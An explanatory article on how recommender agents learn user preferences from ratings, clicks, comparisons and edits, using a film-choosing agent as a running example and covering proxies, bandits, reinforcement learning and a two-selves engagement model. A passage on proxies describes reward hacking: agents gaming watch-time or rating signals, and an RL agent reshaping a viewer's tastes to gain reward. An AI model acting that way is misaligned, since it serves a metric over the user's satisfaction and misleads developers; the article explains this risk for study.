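# How recommender agents learn from user feedback when the goal is subjective

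## What a recommender agent is and why its goal is hard to check

A recommender system is software that suggests to a person items such as films, songs, products, news stories or social network posts, from a collection too large to browse. One common method finds people whose past choices resemble this person's and suggests what those people liked. Another finds items that share features with things the person liked before. Many services combine the two. The system usually produces a ranked list, and the person picks from it.

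A recommender agent selects or suggests items for a person over repeated interactions and adjusts to that person's reactions. It may also ask questions, look things up, or act on its own choice, for instance by starting a film or placing an order. Its goal, the person's satisfaction, is subjective. Whether the agent has achieved it depends on the person's own judgement, so no outside test can settle the question. Developers therefore train these agents on quantities they can measure, chiefly ratings and engagement (use of a service, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits), hoping that these follow satisfaction closely enough.

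### A film every evening

A recommender agent might pick one film each evening for one viewer. Its inputs are the films she has watched and abandoned, a few old ratings, the day of the week, the catalogue, and whatever she types that evening, such as "something short, nothing bleak". One evening it uses these to choose a 95-minute heist comedy. She presses play, stops after forty minutes and goes to bed without rating it. The agent logs the play and the stop, lowers its estimate of how much she likes heist comedies, and picks a little differently the next evening.

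The last step is the least certain. She may have stopped because the film was dull, or because she was tired and plans to finish it on Thursday. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that work through code, lists similar ambiguities for recommenders in general: people click on things out of convenience, skip things because the moment is wrong, and want something else in the next session. Feedback can also arrive late. Netflix (2024) describes a member who plays a few minutes of a recommended show on the first day and takes several weeks to finish it. By then the system has made many more choices without knowing how that one turned out. Some feedback never arrives, since not every member rates what they have watched.

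*Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recommender agents, describes this loop in a general form. At each turn *t*, the agent receives an input *u_t* from the user, which may be a request, a constraint or a reaction. It then chooses an action *a_t* from a set *A*, using the history *h_t* of the exchange and an internal state *s_t*, which holds its profile of the user and its memory. In a classical recommender, every action has the form "recommend item *i*". For the film agent, *A* can also contain "ask whether she is watching alone", "look up the running time" and "start playback".

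### From ranked lists to agents

Recommenders that ask questions date back to at least 1979, when Elaine Rich built Grundy, a book recommender that questioned its users and sorted them into stereotypes by their answers. Most newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. These models can hold an open conversation and choose which step to take next.

Lin and colleagues use the term "agentic recommender" for a system that works through several steps towards a goal. It can keep a structured memory from one session to the next and use outside tools such as search engines, databases and ranking programs. If its developers allow it, it can also add an item to a shopping cart or make a reservation. They contrast this with the many recommenders that use a language model only to answer a prompt in fluent sentences, with little memory beyond the current conversation.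 They counted roughly 30 papers on agentic recommenders in 2024 and over 90 in 2025. They also stress that many of these systems still end by showing a ranked list, so "agent" often describes how a system produces its list more than anything the user would notice.

Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo (2025), in *The Future is Agentic*, illustrate the difference with a user who wants a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about colours and diets, learns that the food must be gluten free, proposes some items, and revises them when the user asks for a larger cake and some balloons. A similar request to the film agent would be "something for four people, one of them nine years old, over by ten". The agent would ask whether the child can follow subtitles, check which films are available tonight, and remember next month that the child was frightened of clowns. It would also have to keep its memory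 up to date, since details such as the child's age change. Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo warn that stale memories can contaminate later rankings and that a wrong summary can distort the whole profile.

The extra machinery also does not reliably produce better picks. A pilot study by the same authors used Amazon shopping data to compare a single call to a language model with several multi-agent pipelines. Each method received the same user histories and candidate products, and ranked what the user would choose next. On representative samples, any pipeline that improved on the single call in one respect did worse in another. Splitting the work among agents helped mainly for users with very varied histories. The study tested only ranking, so it leaves open how much a well-chosen question helps users who do not yet know what they want.

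### Feedback, rewards and proxies

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-down or a written correction like "no more films about divorce". Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains the two buttons that replaced its five-star scale. A thumbs-up means that the member likes a title and wants similar ones, and a thumbs-down means that the system should stop suggesting that title. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as evidence of preference, such as a click, a skip, a purchase or the forty minutes of heist comedy. When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the disc. Streaming records viewing automatically, so the film agent has far more implicit feedback than explicit.

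The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as π(*y*|*x*), the probability of taking action *y* in situation *x*. The agent learns by changing these probabilities. On a weeknight after a run of thrillers, the film agent's policy might propose a comedy with probability 0.6, propose another thriller with probability 0.3, and ask a question with probability 0.1.

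To change them in a useful direction, the developers need a score for each choice, but the viewer rates perhaps one film in ten. They can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the missing feedback, then use its predictions to train or select the policy. For the film agent, the reward model would take a film, an evening and a viewing history and predict the viewer's rating. Liu and colleagues describe the version that chatbot developers use. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

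Both the predicted rating and the viewing time are proxy signals, measurable quantities that developers optimise in place of the satisfaction they are meant to indicate. Netflix calls the quantity it trains on a "proxy reward" and describes how its engineers improve it. They form a hypothesis about what is associated with long-term satisfaction, define a new proxy, train a new policy on it, and compare that policy with the old one in a controlled trial on members. The film agent's engineers might start with minutes watched, notice that this measure favours long films as well as good ones, and switch to the share of the film she finishes.

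Switching measures does not end the problem, because training favours any policy that scores higher, whatever the reason. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. A film agent rewarded for minutes watched can drift towards recommending very long films and series with frequent cliffhangers. If it is rewarded for finished films, it can drift towards short, undemanding ones. If it is rewarded for thumbs-up, it can learn to ask for the rating just after a rousing finale. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Liu and colleagues note the same danger in chatbots, where a policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without improving its answers. The usual precaution is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which limits the exploitation but does not correct the reward model.

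According to *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), many early recommenders on the open web showed people the items they were most likely to click on, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles whether or not the content had any substance. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook began using dwell time, the time a person spends on a page before returning to the list, because it is harder to game. Stray and colleagues note that optimising for time in the app may reduce clickbait but foster more addiction.

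The general rule is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research terms, gives Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### Checking code and checking an evening

Some tasks have results that can be checked objectively. For example, an agent that writes a program to sort a list of dates can run it against a set of tests, which pass or fail regardless of anyone's opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other such domains: mathematics, where software can verify a derivation; formal logic; factual questions with an answer in a database; and games, which have a winner. In these domains, developers can train the agent on the result of the check instead of using a reward model, a learned model of human judgement that the agent could exploit.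 The reward is verify(*y*, *y\**), where *y* is the agent's answer and *y\** is the reference it has to match or satisfy.

Passing a test is still only a proxy for correctness, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* acknowledges that incorrect programs can pass through gaps in their tests. Fu and colleagues treat this as a central open problem for coding agents, because tests don't fully specify what the user wanted. The line between checkable and subjective goals is therefore less clear than the labels suggest. The difference is that a test suite can be repaired. When it lets a bad program through, a second programmer can find the fault, demonstrate it to anyone who doubts it, and add a test that catches it next time.

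The film agent has no *y\**. Some requirements can be checked: the film must be in the catalogue, run under two hours, and not be bleak if the viewer ruled that out, though "bleak" is partly her call. Once several hundred films have passed those filters, no check outside her own judgement can show which was the right one. Fu and colleagues say that recommenders lack a reliable oracle for satisfaction, whereas coding agents can use tests and agents that operate a computer can inspect the state of the screen. An oracle is a procedure that returns the correct verdict on request. They add that other parties have a stake in the choice. The streaming service may want more viewing and a film-maker more exposure, and a single reward that blends these with the viewer's welfare can hide the conflict between them.

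Asking the viewer does not fully solve the problem either, because her answer depends on when she is asked. Halfway through a slick thriller, she would give it nine out of ten. At midnight, with work in the morning, she wishes she had gone to bed. A week later she can barely recall the plot, but she keeps thinking about a slow film she nearly switched off. An agent that learns from the first answer will end up recommending different films from one that learns from the third. Stray and colleagues favour the later answer. They cite arguments from political philosophy and bioethics that informed, reflective judgements are better than immediate ones, and survey evidence that many people watch more television than they endorse in retrospect. They suggest showing users a summary of the past month and asking how well it matches their goals. This preference is reasonable, but it rests on a view about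 which of a person's judgements should count, and a viewer could fairly reply that she only wanted two hours of enjoyment. The later answer is also harder to collect, and it arrives after the agent has already made more recommendations.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much all this matters depends partly on how much the agent does before anyone asks the viewer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the same film agent with the same underlying model could run at any of their five levels. Each level takes its name from the user's role:

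- **Operator (level 1):** the viewer browses and decides, and the agent offers a synopsis or a suggestion when she asks for one.
- **Collaborator (level 2):** she and the agent draw up a shortlist together, and she can edit it or take over at any point.
- **Consultant (level 3):** the agent runs the search and asks about her mood and her company, and she steers it by answering.
- **Approver (level 4):** the agent picks the film and comes to her only when it is stuck or when the step is consequential, such as paying for a rental.
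- **Observer (level 5):** the film starts at eight, and all she can do is read the log or switch the agent off.

Lin and colleagues have their own autonomy scale, from 0 to 6, but it ranks systems largely by their technical features (planning, memory, tools, and several agents working together). A system can therefore rank high and still ask the viewer's permission for everything.

Feng and colleagues consider level 4 well suited to work with many small, low-risk decisions, and choosing a film fits that description very well. They also ask how designers can keep an approver from approving whatever appears without thinking. When an agent learns from its user, careless approval weakens both the user's control and the agent's evidence about what the user wants. At level 3, the viewer tells the agent in words what she wants. At level 4, the agent mostly gets a yes, which may mean that she likes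 the choice or just that she didn't bother to look for another. A strict level 5 leaves her no way to give explicit feedback, so the agent has to learn from whether she keeps watching.

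## How feedback is turned into a model of a user's preferences

A film recommender that records only plays and stops needs a rule for turning them into estimates of what the viewer likes. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how liking something affects behaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this assumption easy to see because the designers must state it as two numbers.

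Suppose the agent has to estimate whether the viewer likes comedies, starting from a probability of 0.5. Its designers assume that she plays a suggested comedy with probability 0.7 if she likes the genre and 0.3 if she dislikes it. After one play, the rule gives:

P(likes | play) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

Each further play multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Three plays bring the odds to 12.7 to 1, or a probability of about 0.93. But a play is weaker evidence if she often puts on whatever is at the top of the screen while she cooks. If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, each play multiplies the odds by only 1.22, and three plays move the belief from 0.5 to about 0.65. It would take thirteen plays in a row to reach 0.93.

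Unbroken runs of plays are also rare. In this model a skip cancels a play, so the agent's confidence depends on how far plays are ahead of skips. In the first case, a viewer who likes comedies gets three plays ahead after seven or eight suggestions on average. In the noisy case, she has to get thirteen ahead to make the agent equally sure, which takes about 130 suggestions. At one film an evening, that is about a week in the first case and more than four months in the noisy one. If the designers enter 0.7 and 0.3 when the truth is 0.55 and 0.45, the agent will be 93% sure after a lead of three plays, when it should be only 65% sure.

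### Matrix factorisation

A separate belief for every genre is a crude description of taste, and most viewers have watched only a tiny part of the catalogue. Matrix factorisation starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the method uses other people's ratings to predict the missing entries.

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the standard version. Each user *u* has a list of numbers *x_u*, and each film *i* has a list *y_i* of the same length, typically 20 to 100 numbers. Each position in the lists stands for some trait, or factor. The film's number gives how much of the trait it has, and the user's number gives how much she likes that trait. The predicted rating is:

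r̂_ui = μ + b_u + b_i + x_u · y_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b_u* is how far this user's ratings tend to be above or below μ, and *b_i* is the same for the film's ratings. The last term multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a critical user named Joe gives 0.3 less, so the estimate is 3.9 before accounting for Joe's taste. If Joe's list is (1.0, −0.5) and the film's is (−0.4, 0.4), the last term is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, and the prediction falls to 3.3.

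The system finds the numbers by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values that keeps it from fitting the quirks of a few ratings. It can do this by going through the ratings one at a time and adjusting both lists slightly to reduce the error. Nobody labels the factors, but when Koren and colleagues plotted the two most important ones in Netflix's data, one ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones.

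The method assumes that a few traits, common to all users, explain taste, and that a rating measures liking once the system has adjusted for how harshly or generously each user rates. It also treats taste as fixed unless the designers add time to the model. Koren and colleagues let *b_u*, *b_i* and *x_u* change over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. They also point out that the person who rates for a household can change.

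### Behaviour as confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky adapted the method to a television service that had no ratings (*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, 2008). They let *r_ui* be the number of times user *u* watched programme *i*, so 0.7 means 70% of one showing and 2 means two full viewings. They argue that this number should not be read as a rating, because someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she only quite likes every week.

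They therefore split it into a preference *p_ui*, which is 1 if she watched any of the programme and 0 if she watched none, and a confidence *c_ui* in that preference:

c_ui = 1 + α r_ui

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing, and 40 worked well in their tests. The system then chooses the lists *x_u* and *y_i* to minimise:

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖²)

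The first sum covers every pair of user and programme, including pairs with no viewing. The second part is the penalty on large values, and λ sets its strength. For the heist comedy that the viewer abandoned after 40 of its 95 minutes, *r* is about 0.42, so the preference is 1 and the confidence is about 18. A film she has never opened has a preference of 0 and a confidence of 1. An error on the heist comedy therefore adds about eighteen times as much to the total as an equal error on the unopened film. The formula counts the abandoned comedy as something she liked, which is questionable. Hu and colleagues allow for a minimum viewing time before the preference becomes 1.

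They trained the model on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes and tested it on programmes that each household watched for the first time in the following week. The score was the average position of those programmes in the household's ranked list, where 0% is the top and random guessing gives 50%. Ranking everything by popularity scored 16.46%, and the full model with 200 factors scored 8.35%. They also compared three ways of interpreting the same viewing records, each with 100 factors. Treating viewing amounts as ratings scored 13.40%, using only the watched-or-not preference scored 10.49%, and adding the confidence weights to that preference scored 8.56%. The change in interpretation therefore lowered the score by more than a third.

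The model treats more viewing as stronger evidence that someone likes a programme, but people often leave the television on and fall asleep. Hu and colleagues therefore halved the weight of the third programme after a change of channel and reduced the weight of the fifth almost to zero. They also found that the model did hardly better for heavy viewers than for moderate ones, possibly because several people shared the heavy viewers' sets. Their test measured how well the model predicted viewing, though they acknowledge that a recommender's purpose is to find things people would otherwise have missed.

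Researchers still use the 2008 model as a benchmark. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) keeps the model but bases its confidence weights on how uncertain a user's repeated feedback on an item is. It assigns a confidence of 0 to items the user has never interacted with, whereas Hu and colleagues assigned them 1. Designers still have to choose whether to treat an unwatched item as weak evidence of dislike or as no evidence.

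### Comparing two films at a time

A comparison avoids the problem that one viewer's four stars are another's three. The film agent can offer two films and record which one she takes. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If films *i* and *j* have scores *s_i* and *s_j* for this viewer, the probability that she prefers *i* is:

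P(i over j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. To learn the scores, the system searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Chatbot developers commonly use this formula to train their reward models.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between films' scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction. The agent can learn that a user prefers a heist comedy to a documentary without learning whether she would enjoy either, or would rather read. The model also gives each film a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If she picks a comedy over a thriller on Monday, the thriller over a documentary on Tuesday and the documentary over the comedy on Sunday, the model has to treat at least one of those choices as noise, although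 her mood may explain all three.

Users seldom make explicit comparisons. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Human Feedback* (Gao, 2024) notes that these comparisons come mostly from annotators and are expensive to collect, and that a person using an agent normally sees only one output. When a screen shows a row of five films, a click on one provides similar information, because the user chose it over the other four. The multinomial logit model extends the formula to this case by dividing e^(s_i) by the sum of e^(s_j) over every film j on display.

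How a click on a film should be interpreted depends on the films shown beside it. A decent film will get fewer clicks if it always appears beside hits than if it always appears beside duds. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tests this effect in simulation. The researchers presented 25 items only alongside the most popular fifth of the catalogue, then only alongside the least popular fifth, and measured how far each model's ranking of the 25 moved. They left out models that consider each item separately, because earlier work had found those more vulnerable to such distortions than the multinomial logit.

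### Exposure bias

Every method that learns from logs is limited because users can react only to what the system shows them. The log has no response for a film the agent never offered, and it may have none for a film the viewer saw and didn't want. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this problem as exposure bias, in which a missing click need not mean dislike. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) argues against treating films a viewer saw but passed over as rejected, since they may interest her on another day. An agent that starts with thrillers will gather evidence mostly about thrillers, and may then keep suggesting them because it has the most evidence about them.

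Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare the problem to a medical study in which doctors give a drug mainly to the patients they expect to benefit. The average result among treated patients then misrepresents what the drug would do for everyone. Statisticians correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. The propensity *P_i* is the probability that item *i* enters the data, and each observation counts 1/*P_i* times, so that a rare observation stands in for the similar ones that are missing. For one viewer and a catalogue of *N* films with ratings *r_i*, the estimate of her average rating is:

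(1/N) Σ r_i / P_i

where the sum covers only the films with a recorded rating.

Take a catalogue of 50 thrillers, which the viewer would rate 5, and 50 romances, which she would rate 1. Her true average is 3. The agent shows each thriller with probability 0.4 and each romance with probability 0.04, and she rates whatever she sees. A typical log holds 20 thrillers and 2 romances, and its plain average is 102/22, or about 4.6. With weights, each thriller counts 2.5 times and each romance 25 times:

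(20 × 5 × 2.5 + 2 × 1 × 25) / 100 = (250 + 50) / 100 = 3

The correction is right on average, but it can vary widely when some propensities are small. If the log happens to include a third romance, the estimate rises to 3.25, even though the extra rating was only one star. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 125, instead of by 100 gives 2.6, so the low rating lowers the estimate, as it should. Schnabel and colleagues also use this self-normalised variant, which usually varies less but has a small bias.

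They tested the correction on a complete table of film ratings, revealing about 5% of it in a pattern that imitated real users, who rarely rate films they dislike. They compared two deliberately faulty predictors. The first gave five stars to many films that users would rate 1, and the second gave five stars to the same number of films that users would rate 4. The first predictor's true average error was 0.102 stars, and the second's was 0.026. The unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first predictor look much more accurate than the second. The weighted estimates, averaged over 50 trials, matched the true errors to three decimal places.

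In that test the researchers knew every propensity exactly. A service knows them when it decides at random what to show and records the odds. When users browse and choose for themselves, the service has to estimate them, and a wrong estimate gives a wrong correction. Unbiased ratings, such as ratings of randomly chosen films, can help correct the estimates, but *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes them as costly and few. The method also needs every propensity to be above zero, since no weight can recover a film that had no chance of appearing. It corrects only for which films are in the log, so if plays are a poor sign of enjoyment, weighting them properly doesn't fix that.

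### Bandits

An agent that chooses what to show can give every option a propensity above zero. Bandit algorithms do this by balancing exploration, which means trying options whose value is uncertain, against exploitation, which means repeating options that have done well. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them must spend money on all of them to learn which pays best.

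One family of rules adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's record so far. The agent picks the genre *a* with the highest value of:

m_a + k √(ln t / n_a)

Here *m_a* is the share of suggestions from that genre that she played, *n_a* is the number of such suggestions, *t* is the total number of suggestions, and *k* sets how much the agent explores. Suppose she has played 6 of 10 comedies and 1 of 2 documentaries, and *k* is 0.5. Comedies score 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85, and documentaries score 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The agent suggests a documentary, even though she has played a smaller share of them, because two suggestions are so little evidence. If she skips it, documentaries drop to about 0.80 and the agent goes back to comedies. The bonus for documentaries then grows slowly until the agent suggests another one.

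Another rule, Thompson sampling, uses beliefs like those in the Bayesian example. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. If the probability that the viewer likes comedies is 0.93, the agent treats her as a comedy lover 93% of the time and as someone who dislikes comedies the other 7%. It automatically explores less as evidence accumulates. Because the choice is random with known odds, the agent can also record the propensities that inverse weighting requires. Developers can then use old logs to estimate how a new policy would have performed. If the old policy suggested a documentary with probability 0.1 and the new one would suggest it with probability 0.5, each logged play of a documentary counts five times.

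Bandit methods assume that the reward for a choice arrives soon after it and that the choice does not affect later rewards. These assumptions are often roughly true for headlines on a news page, but they are doubtful for films, because a viewer who has just watched four heist films in a row may enjoy a fifth less.

### Reinforcement learning over whole sessions

Reinforcement learning drops the second half of that assumption. The agent is in a state *s_t*, which summarises the session so far, takes an action *a_t* and receives a reward *r_t*, and the action helps to determine the next state. Training favours actions that lead to a high total over time:

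G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In a weekend of three films with γ at 0.9, opening with a slick thriller might earn a reward of 1.0 but leave the viewer jaded, so the next two films earn 0.4 each. The total is 1.0 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.68. Opening with a slower drama might earn 0.6, with the next two films earning 0.8 each, totaling 0.6 + 0.72 + 0.65 = 1.97. A bandit that compares only the opening rewards chooses the thriller, while an agent trained on the total chooses the drama.

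The agent does not have these totals in advance. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the new state. If the estimate for the drama is 1.5, the reward is 0.6, the best estimate for the new state is 1.6 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 2.04. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 1.5 to about 1.55. Over many sessions, these updates carry the effects of an early choice back into the estimate for that choice.

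Learning this way takes a lot of data, and logs from an older policy are harder to reuse because the weights for each choice are multiplied together across the session. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The method also assumes that the state includes everything relevant about the viewer and that the sum of the rewards reflects what she wants from the whole session. If the rewards are minutes watched, the agent learns to plan ahead to increase total viewing time. It can also get more reward by changing her later tastes, whether or not she would welcome the change.

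### Written profiles, corrections and edits

All these methods store the viewer's preferences as numbers that she would struggle to read. An agent that runs on a language model can instead write them down as text. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Fu and colleagues describe it as stateless and assign memory to the surrounding software, which stores notes and includes the relevant ones in later calls. A note might read "likes clever heist plots; no films about divorce; usually stops at eleven".

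Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, built an agent that writes such a profile from one person's reading history. For each article or book in the history, a language model proposes interests that might explain it. The system groups similar proposals, and the model writes one description per group, such as "indie folk music with acoustic arrangements". A second model converts descriptions and items into lists of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar they are. The score of an item *c* is:

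score(c) = Σ w_k × sim(d_k, c)

where *d_k* is the *k*-th interest, sim is its similarity to the item, and *w_k* is its weight. For the film viewer, the interests might be clever heists (weight 0.5), short comedies (0.3) and space documentaries (0.2). A film with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 then scores 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65.

The system fits the weights to the items that the user did and did not click on. The language model then rewrites the text of the profile using examples of items that the profile ranked well and badly, and the system tests the new version on a part of the history that it had set aside. After up to ten rewrites, the system keeps the version that did best. Throughout, items that the user saw but did not click on count against an interest, although the user may have ignored them for other reasons. The profile also depends on which items the original service showed.

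Users can correct the profile by editing it. Li and colleagues simulated this for 100 users of a news service. After they added an interest in a topic such as politics or music, 88% of users received recommendations on that topic. After they deleted the interests related to a topic, 15% of users still received recommendations on it, partly because other interests overlapped with it. They don't report the rates before the edits, so the size of the change is uncertain. The system also cannot represent a dislike. A user can delete "true crime", which removes a reason to suggest it, but cannot enter "never show me true crime".

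Users' edits to the agent's output are another source of evidence. In Gao's framework for writing assistants, the user supplies a task, the agent infers a preference from earlier rounds and writes a draft, and the user revises the draft to suit a preference that she never states. The edit distance *c_t* between the draft and the revision in round *t* is roughly the amount of text she inserted and deleted. The agent tries to minimize the sum of *c_t* over all rounds. In Gao's example, a user turns a paragraph about the history of farming into terse bullet points.

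An edit is more specific than a thumbs-down because it contains the version the user wanted, but it doesn't include her reason. The user in the example may want bullet points everywhere, only in summaries, or only that day, and Gao lists this ambiguity among the main difficulties. The film viewer who swaps a three-hour epic for a 90-minute comedy in her weekend list could be objecting to the length, the genre or the lead actor. An agent that learns from edits treats a small edit as a sign of a good draft, so careless approval misleads it here too. If the agent writes the wrong reason into its memory, the user can at least find the note and correct it.

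### Learning from similar users and learning from one

Matrix factorisation draws on data from many people, so it can suggest a film unlike anything in a viewer's history because others with her tastes enjoyed it. It works without a description of the film but needs ratings or viewing records, which new films and new viewers lack. Recommender researchers call this the cold-start problem. Koren and colleagues suggest filling out a new user's profile with her browsing and known attributes such as age group, and note that methods based on an item's content work better for new items. Lack of data is also a problem for established titles. Hu and colleagues found that their model predicted the viewing of popular programmes far more accurately than that of obscure ones.

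An agent that learns from one person alone avoids some of this. It can match a new film to a written interest as soon as the film has a description, and a new user can begin by typing "I enjoy sci-fi". It has much less evidence to learn from, but Li and colleagues found that it could still predict better than conventional recommenders and language-model rivals on news and book data. They tested 300 randomly chosen users at a time and repeated the test five times. They measured the probability that a system ranks an item the user chose above one she did not, so 50% is chance. On news, a conventional neural recommender trained on about 94,000 users scored 67.8%, and a stronger rival built on a language model scored 71.7%. The single-user profiles started at about 58% and reached 76.9% after rewriting. On books, the profiles scored 69.6%, against 66.6% for the best rival.

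The result is encouraging for single-user learning, though it comes from logged clicks and ratings in two domains where text describes the items well. The profiles also depended indirectly on other people, because the language model used to guess why someone read an article had learned from many people's writing which interests tend to go together. This partly replaced the information that matrix factorisation gets from similar users. Li and colleagues propose adding information from similar users in future versions, partly so that the agent can find interests that don't yet appear in a person's own history.

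## Formal models of the gap between behaviour and satisfaction

An agent that predicts plays perfectly can still serve a viewer badly if she often plays films that she later wishes she had skipped. A common remedy is to rank items by a weighted sum of several signals. Suppose people watch film A for 20 minutes on average, and 80% of them call it worthwhile when asked. They watch film B for 40 minutes, and 30% call it worthwhile. A simple combined score is:

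score = minutes + *w* × share worthwhile

Film A scores 20 + 0.8*w* and film B scores 40 + 0.3*w*, where the weight *w* converts the share of viewers who call a film worthwhile into equivalent minutes of viewing. A scores higher than B only when *w* exceeds 40. When *w* is 30, A scores 44 and B scores 49. When *w* is 50, A scores 60 and B scores 55. At a weight of 40, a rise of ten percentage points in that share counts as much as four more minutes of viewing.

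The data on the two films don't determine *w*, so someone at the service has to choose it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform with over 400 million daily users, reports that the platform's business goals determine its ranking weights and that its revenue depends on engagement. A service can instead look for weights that keep users coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a workshop where participants discussed such weights and reported that effortful or deliberate actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, tend to deserve more weight than passive ones. The film service could try *w* at 30 and at 50 on separate groups of members and keep the value that brings more of them back. Whether that value also serves members best depends on why they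 watch and why they return.

### Two selves and one viewer

Most user models rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine a platform whose owners want to make users happy but can see only their behaviour. They compare the owners to a party host who keeps refilling the bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it.

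In their model, two decision-makers share each user. The impulsive self reacts to the item just consumed. The reflective self looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. For a viewer whose service plays the next episode automatically, the model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an episode to the reflective self.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.
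- *q* is the probability, after each episode, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an episode hooks the impulsive self, so that the next one starts without any decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self still wants more, each episode yields a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1−*q*) episodes on average. After that the viewer has had enough, but she can leave only when an episode fails to hook her. The delay adds *p*/(1−*p*) unwanted episodes on average, and each costs her *W*. Therefore:

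average session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

average utility = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

If the average utility would be negative, the reflective self does not start a session at all. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.75, raising the moreishness has these effects:

| *p* | Episodes per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
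| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who measures only session length sees steady progress until the viewer abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always give the user no net benefit. If *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.875, however, the average session is again eight episodes long but its utility is 8, so the engineer cannot distinguish the two cases by average length alone.

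Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake if an episode's value rises with its moreishness, for example if *v* = 2 + *p*. Utility then peaks at *p* = 0.5, where the viewer watches five episodes and gains 5, compared with 4 at *p* = 0. Session length peaks at a *p* of about 0.88, where she watches 11.5 episodes and gains nothing.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that, when the two goals favour different content, the content that maximises engagement must either be more moreish than the content that maximises utility, or hold people's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case can arise without an impulsive self, for example when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. The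 guarantee is fairly loose, however. If *p* never exceeds 0.1, every value lies within 0.1 of 2, and the best session averages four episodes, their bound still allows a loss of about 1 from a utility of about 4.

A platform can look for signs of which case it is in by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if *q* is greater than *p*, and eventually falls if *p* is greater. The platform can also insert a break. Viewers who still want to watch will carry on, while those who are merely hooked have a chance to leave, so many departures suggest moreish content.

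The model assumes that a viewer correctly predicts the average utility of a session before she starts it. It leaves out habits and any other change in her preferences. It also puts her considered judgement ahead of her enjoyment in the moment, as Stray and colleagues do.

### Enrichment and temptation

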